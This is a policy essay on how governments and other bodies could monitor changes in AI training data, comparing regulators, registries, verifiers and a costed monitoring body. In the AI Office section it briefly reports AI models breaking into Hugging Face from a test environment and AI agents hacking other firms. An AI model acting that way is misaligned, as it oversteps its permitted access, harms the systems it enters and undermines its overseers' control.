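Governments could limit the danger by restricting compulsory measures to a few harms that nearly everyone agrees on. Images of child sexual abuse are the clearest case, and data that could help someone start a pandemic is another. Bloomfield and colleagues want their data levels to be clear and narrow for similar reasons, which include protecting research and free expression. Gupta and colleagues warn against regulating in reaction to vaguely defined harms, and argue that policymakers should ask how much risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

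A narrow list can grow, however. A legislature could make that harder by requiring evidence that each entry measurably increases a dangerous ability, and by having entries expire unless renewed. The list would also leave out bias and missing languages, where people disagree about the right balance. For those, disclosure and public funding seem better suited than compulsory removal. Developers could choose not to use a government-funded archive of Norwegian newspapers, for example.

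Another approach is to ask the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. The researchers turned the most widely supported suggestions into a written constitution and used it to train a model. About half of the ideas in this constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model showed less bias across nine social categories than one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and was about as capable.

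That experiment shows that developers can use public preferences to train a model, but Anthropic chose to run it and was free to ignore the result. The participants also came from one country and voted on principles, which are easier to discuss than a data mixture or a classifier's cut-off. To consult the public about data, a developer could train two small models, one with a disputed filter and one without, and let a panel of citizens compare the models' answers before deciding which corpus to use.

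## Who should do the monitoring

The European Commission's AI Office and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, already question the largest developers about their training data. So far, both have mostly asked for documents. Neither is known to track how a corpus changes between versions, but researchers have proposed several institutions that could.

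### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office can demand documents and information from a provider (Article 91 of the AI Act), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), and order the provider to correct a problem (Article 93). It can also have a model taken off the market. The Office has been able to use these powers, and to fine companies, since 2 August 2026. Providers' duties began a year earlier, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

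It is less clear whether these powers let the Office inspect the data itself. The technical documentation the Office can demand must describe where the training data came from, how much there was, and how the provider selected and cleaned it. The article on evaluations mentions access to the model and its source code, but not to the training data. The Office could argue that it needs the data to judge whether a provider has complied, and a provider with secrets to protect would probably challenge that in court.

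The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described them to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, the Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, including some that had not published a training-data summary and some that had ignored informal questions about copyright. A company that doesn't answer gets a second request and then risks a fine.

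So on training data, the Office has started by asking whether the paperwork exists and whether the company respects copyright. That is a sensible start, since a regulator can't compare two summaries if a company has published neither. But none of the reported questions would have revealed the 6,000 car-maintenance answers in the worked example.

The Office also depends on others to tell it about problems. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Unlike a break-in, a change in fine-tuning data usually has no victim who may notice it. Mätzler reports that the Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build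 on other firms' models. The whistleblower tool may matter most for data, because an employee is one of the few people who could know that a file is missing from the manifest.

According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), by October the AI Office was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms, and lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reaches. Such cases will probably occupy staff who might otherwise read data documentation. The Commission said in 2025 that the Office had more than 125 employees, but they also handle research funding and industrial policy, and the figure doesn't show how many could inspect a corpus.

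Investigations may also far outlast the models they concern. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. If the Commission adopts the draft, a developer would be wise to keep the manifests for models it withdrew long ago.

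### The UK's Information Commissioner

The ICO has asked more about training data itself, though only where the data concerns people. At the end of 2024, after a consultation that drew more than 200 responses, it found "a serious lack of transparency" about training data (Almond, 2024, *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people*). The next year it set up a programme to supervise the developers of large general models. It chose 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their UK market share and their use of higher-risk training data (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

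In October 2026, the ICO announced that ten of the 11 had changed their practices or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. It had paused its work with xAI after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot. Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, lists what the ICO expects of a developer that trains on personal data:

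- identify a lawful basis for using the data
- be meaningfully transparent about it
- let people exercise their rights
- show that its safeguards materially reduce the risk

The published examples are modest. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*, Anthropic updated its privacy policy for people who don't use its products, to explain why it processes personal data at each stage of development. Apple said it would add information to its privacy documents, including details of its exclusion filters. A person whose details are online can learn something from such documents, but not whether last month's crawl contained more personal data than the one before.

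The ICO can go further when it wants to. In January 2026, it described changes to AI products from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta. Its *Millions of UK AI users* (2026) reports that, as one result, companies stopped processing data until they could meet their legal obligations. British law also lets the ICO inspect a company's premises and systems, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In principle, the ICO has a clearer right to examine a training corpus than the AI Office does.

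A harder problem is that ordinary training may not fit the law at all. The ICO acknowledges that current practices make compliance technically difficult, and has raised this with the government. Jameson's *Mind the gap* explains that the problem is worst for sensitive details, such as a person's health or religion, because no exception in the law applies neatly to training a model, yet a broad crawl will almost inevitably pick up such details. In draft guidelines, EU data protection authorities suggest tolerating incidental collection in some cases, if the processing resembles a search engine's and the developer didn't intend to collect the details, could not easily have foreseen doing so, and takes steps to prevent their spread. A developer that kept dated records of its filters would find it much easier to meet those conditions.

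The ICO says it is monitoring whether the ten companies keep their promises. It has about 1,000 staff, most of whom work on matters unrelated to AI, such as ordinary complaints and data breaches. It can easily check ten privacy policies, but it would need a new team to check ten training datasets every month.

### A public service that tests what customers can buy

Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021 that governments build their own capacity to measure AI systems, with no more access than an ordinary customer has. Working within that limit removes most of the obstacles that the AI Office faces. Governments would need no new legal powers and would hold no trade secrets. They could test any product on the market, including foreign ones, without asking the developer.

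A US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides the precedent. In 2019 it examined more than a hundred face-recognition systems, found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups and published 1,200 pages of supporting analysis. Whittlestone and Clark propose that civil servants choose the questions and keep the core datasets and tools, while universities and companies do some of the work under contract. The results could be used in public rankings, like the Energy Star labels on efficient appliances, so that companies compete to do well.

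For training data, such a service could run statistical tests that detect when a model has changed, ask the old and new versions the same questions, and archive each public summary. It could also publish a monthly list of models that changed without an announcement. No public body appears to do this now, and the tests cost so little that a small team could start within weeks.

Customer access does not show what is in the corpus. The monitoring service would probably miss a backdoor, and it would detect a missing language only as poor performance. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which has an interest in governments not asking for more access, and this may also be relevant. He and Whittlestone never claimed that customer access would settle every question, but they wanted governments to have some information of their own, because otherwise companies would write the standards and "mark their own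 work".

They worried more about a body that produces excellent measurements that nobody uses. They propose starting with small projects that a particular ministry has asked for. The minimal version would be extra money for a team that already does similar work. The UK's AI Security Institute is an obvious candidate, and companies already give it earlier and deeper access than customers get.

### Confidential reports and identity checks

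Hausenloy and colleagues assume instead that the government has to see the data. Large developers would give their datasets to a government auditor through a secure platform, along with a report on the data's size, sources and composition, the filters, and "significant changes in data practices".

Giving an auditor the datasets themselves has a large advantage over the reporting triggers in current law. Under California's SB 53, a developer decides whether an update was substantial before anyone else hears of it. An auditor with the datasets can compare them and make that decision instead. The comparison would list the car-maintenance file separately, even if the developer didn't think it worth mentioning.

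The second half of Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal would require data vendors to check who their customers are, as banks must do to make money laundering harder. A vendor would verify the identity of anyone buying large amounts of data, or certain types of it, keep records of the sale, and disclose the buyer to the government. At present a developer can buy huge datasets in private deals that leave no public trace.

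These checks would work best for material that few people sell, such as measurements of dangerous viruses or expert-written examples. They would miss most of a typical corpus, because Common Crawl gives its archive away, companies crawl the web themselves, and developers that generate synthetic data have no vendor. A threshold based on quantity would also miss the car-maintenance answers, so regulators would have to choose the types of data carefully.

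Collecting the datasets would create a risk of theft. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that someone who stole pre-training data might be able to recreate a model of similar performance. A government platform holding every leading developer's corpus would attract intelligence services. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that strict security can address this risk, but it may be better to leave the data with the developers. Each developer could file its manifest and the Merkle root of its corpus with the government, and auditors could inspect the files on the developer's premises.

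The proposal also leaves some of the hardest choices open. Hausenloy and colleagues would apply the rules only above a certain level of spending on training, to spare small companies, but they don't set the figure. They admit that governments would need to build a lot of expertise to make sense of the reports, so their suggested order is sensible. It starts with registered canary strings, to find out how often developers use data they shouldn't, then adds reporting and identity checks, and ends with compulsory filtering only if necessary.

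### National registries

A regulator can't monitor models it doesn't know about, and even the AI Accountability Lab can only estimate how many training-data summaries are missing. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that governments keep a national registry of large models. Developers would disclose the basic facts to the registry in confidence.

An entry for each version could list only the developer, the date, the computing power used, the Merkle root of the corpus, and the earlier models it builds on or learned from. Writing one would take perhaps an hour for a developer that already keeps a manifest, and the root would prevent the developer from changing its account of the data later.

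China comes closest to having such a system. Its authorities had recorded 346 generative AI services by March 2025. They assess a service's safety and content before they accept a filing, which makes the Chinese registry a form of licensing. Critics fear that registries in democracies could also become a way to refuse permission, even if they begin as a formality. A legislature could reduce that risk by requiring the registry to accept every complete entry and by giving any power to block a model to a different body.

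Registries work poorly for open-weight models. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and many are lightly modified copies of others. A registry could not usefully track them all, so it would have to cover only the original release and perhaps a few widely used descendants.

### Licensed private verifiers

Governments struggle to hire people who understand frontier training, so another proposal would have private companies do the checking. Under the "regulatory markets" that Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed, the government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each developer must choose and pay a licensed regulator. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and one that lets its clients fall short of the required results loses its licence. SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, took up a similar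 idea and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits.

Private firms could pay industry salaries, and a firm that checked ten corpora would learn things no single developer knows. A developer might also rather show its data to a contractor it can sue than to a government.

A verifier that depends on its clients for income has a reason to please them. Issuers of mortgage securities paid credit-rating agencies for their ratings, and the agencies gave top ratings to securities that collapsed in 2008. Threatening to revoke a verifier's licence is a weak threat if only three or four firms can do the work.

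An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported figures just under the legal limit. For a random half of several hundred factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Pollution is easier to measure than the contents of training data, so the result may not carry over fully. Still, the best available evidence is against a law that lets developers choose and pay their own private verifiers.

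### Researchers and civil society

Outsiders have found many of the known problems with training data. A researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory found the abuse images linked from LAION-5B, and a university lab is grading the EU summaries. Neither had a contract with the companies concerned or needed their approval. Outsiders can also ask questions that a regulator has no mandate to ask, such as which dialects a filter removes.

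Outside researchers depend on what developers make public. They could search LAION-5B because it was open to anyone, but they could not have searched a closed corpus in the same way. As a result, the most open developers have the best-studied datasets and receive criticism that their more secretive competitors avoid.

For social media, the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply to a national regulator for access to a large platform's internal data if they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and are studying risks to the public. A similar rule for training data could let a vetted team run searches on a developer's premises and take out only the results. Developers would object because academics move on to jobs with their rivals, but they already face this risk with their own engineers.

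Funding is the other weakness. Whittlestone and Clark point out that projects at think tanks and companies can be short-lived, while monitoring is useful mainly if it continues for years. They also predicted that if governments didn't build this capacity, industry would pay for measurement that suits its own interests. A public grant for an archive of summaries and test results would be a cheap precaution.

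### International arrangements

A national regulator has little power over a developer abroad that doesn't need access to that regulator's market. Hausenloy and colleagues see this as a particular danger for data, because an unregulated model could generate dangerous synthetic text that developers in other countries then train on.

The International Atomic Energy Agency is a weak model for monitoring training data, though people often suggest creating a similar agency. Its inspectors can account for nuclear material such as uranium by weighing it, but inspectors have no comparable way to count the copies of a dataset.

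Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a more practical model in 2023, based on the international bodies for aviation and shipping. An international organisation would set minimum standards and check whether each country's own regulator enforces them, but would not inspect companies itself. Participating countries would refuse imports of AI products from countries that failed the check. This avoids sending foreign inspectors into companies' data centres, which neither the United States nor China is likely to accept. The main doubt is whether a large economy would block a popular product from another large economy.

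Smaller agreements would help sooner. If the EU, the UK and California accepted the same manifest format, a developer could write one record for all three, and each regulator could check its copy against the others.

### Where the arrangements differ

| Arrangement | Access to the data | Independence from industry | Risk to secrets | Cost to small developers | Foreign and open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
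| AI Office | Documents; right to the corpus untested | High | Low | Moderate | Any model on the EU market; lighter rules for open ones |
| ICO | Can inspect, but only for personal data | High | Low | Moderate | Has won commitments from foreign firms |
| Public testing service | None | High | None | None | Any model it can buy or download |
| Confidential dataset reports | Full | High | High if the government stores copies | None below the threshold | Weak abroad |
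| National registry | A hash and basic facts | High | Very low | Low | Original releases, not modified copies |
| Private verifiers | As much as the licence requires | Low if developers choose and pay them | Moderate | High without a subsidy | Only firms that need a certificate |
| Researchers and civil society | Public material | High, if funding is independent | None | None | Best with open models |
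| International body | None directly | Depends on governments | Low | Indirect | Widest, if large countries join |

The arrangements differ less clearly in technical skill, because the same few thousand people could staff any of them and most already work for developers. Private verifiers could pay them the most, while a public service could offer them unusual access. Whittlestone and Clark note that staff who learn to measure AI would also be useful to the rest of government.

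No option in the table does well on every criterion, but some make up for each other's weaknesses. A testing service, which can't see the data, could notice that a model had changed, and inspectors with access to the data could then look up why. The inspectors need the testing service because they can't predict from the data how the model will behave. They should probably belong to a regulator that already has legal powers. Even with the power to fine, the ICO needed about two years to obtain fairly small changes, and a new body with no powers would wait longer.

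Open-weight models are less of a gap in monitoring than they first appear, because anyone can test them as often as they like without the developer noticing. The ICO's ten companies include DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, so a mid-sized regulator can get a foreign company to cooperate if that company wants British customers. But no regulator can track a copy that someone downloads and fine-tunes at home.

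### Data or computing power

Some researchers would rather monitor computing power than data. Computing power is far easier for a government to monitor because, unlike data, it depends on advanced chips from a handful of manufacturers and on data centres that are visible from the air, and a regulator can count both.

But counting chips doesn't show what a developer does with them. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that nobody can yet reliably monitor how a company uses a data centre once it is built. Computing thresholds also go out of date, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computation.

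This kind of monitoring can barely detect small changes to data. By the usual rule of thumb, fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model on the 3 million tokens of car-maintenance answers takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations (6 × 10¹² × 3 × 10⁶). At 400 trillion operations a second, one processor would take about half a day, though in practice the model would have to be split across many. A regulator watching a data centre with 100,000 processors would see nothing unusual.

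Hausenloy and colleagues also argue that scarce data could slow the race to larger models. They cite estimates that developers will run out of suitable public data between 2026 and 2032, and say that the need for data grows roughly in line with computation. Data and computation grow in line only if the size of the model stays the same. Developers usually enlarge the model and the dataset in the same proportion. Since computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens, a hundred times more computation then requires only ten times more data.

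Synthetic data weakens the argument further. In 2024, Hausenloy and colleagues wrote that it was not yet a viable replacement for human data, but acknowledged that it could become one and that developers could produce it in secret. Two years later, the K2 Team trained a model on a corpus that was nearly half synthetic. Controlling data now looks like a poor way to limit the size of models.

Monitoring training data remains a better way to find out what AI models learn than monitoring computing power. A regulator can use computing power to identify which 20 companies to supervise, then use their data to decide what to examine. Specialised material such as virus measurements is an exception, because a few laboratories produce the data and a regulator may be able to control the supply.

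### What it would cost

Suppose one public body monitors 20 developers, each of which updates its one main model every month, for a total of 240 updates a year. With each update, the developer sends its new manifest and a comparison with the last one, and keeps the data on its own premises. The working days below are assumptions, and experience would change them.

| Task | Assumption | Days a year |
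|---|---|---|
| Read each comparison, including every addition to post-training | 2 days × 240 updates | 480 |
| Run before-and-after tests | 1 day × 240 updates | 240 |
| Investigate suspicious updates | 15 days × 40 updates (one in six) | 600 |
| Inspect each developer once a year | 4 people × 10 days × 20 developers | 800 |
| Total | | 2,120 |

If each reviewer has 180 days a year for this work after holidays, training and meetings, the body needs 12 reviewers. It would also need perhaps 8 engineers to maintain the tests and the reporting platform, 6 lawyers, 4 security specialists, and 5 managers and administrators, for a total staff of 35.

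The main costs would be:

- **Staff:** 35 people at €180,000 each, including pensions and offices, cost €6.3 million.
- **Testing:** Checking 50 behaviours with 8,300 answers from each version requires 830,000 answers per update, or about 200 million a year. At 2 cents to generate and grade each answer, that costs €4 million.
- **Small-model experiments:** For each of the 40 investigations, the body trains two models with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens, one with the suspicious data and one without. Each takes about 4,100 processor-hours. At €3 an hour, all 80 models cost about €1 million.
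- **Everything else:** The secure platform, travel and outside security checks cost perhaps €3 million.

The total is a little over €14 million a year, or roughly €700,000 per developer.

Salaries are the least certain part of the estimate. If the 20 reviewers and engineers cost €500,000 each, which is still less than many of them could earn at a leading developer, the total would rise to about €21 million. Investigating every update instead of one in six would raise the total by a similar amount, to about €22 million, because it would require 17 more reviewers. Both totals are still small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

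The budget covers checking what developers declare, but not proving that they declared everything. If Choi and colleagues' memory tests worked on frontier models, running them on twenty $100 million training runs, at 1.3 percent of the training cost, would cost $26 million, excluding the cost of repeating any training.

Governments could recover the cost of monitoring from the developers. Charging them all the same fee would be unfair, since €700,000 is trivial for OpenAI but could ruin a small open-source lab. A fairer fee would be proportional to the computing power used in training. The fees should go into a common fund, as they did in Gujarat, so that no developer pays its own inspector.
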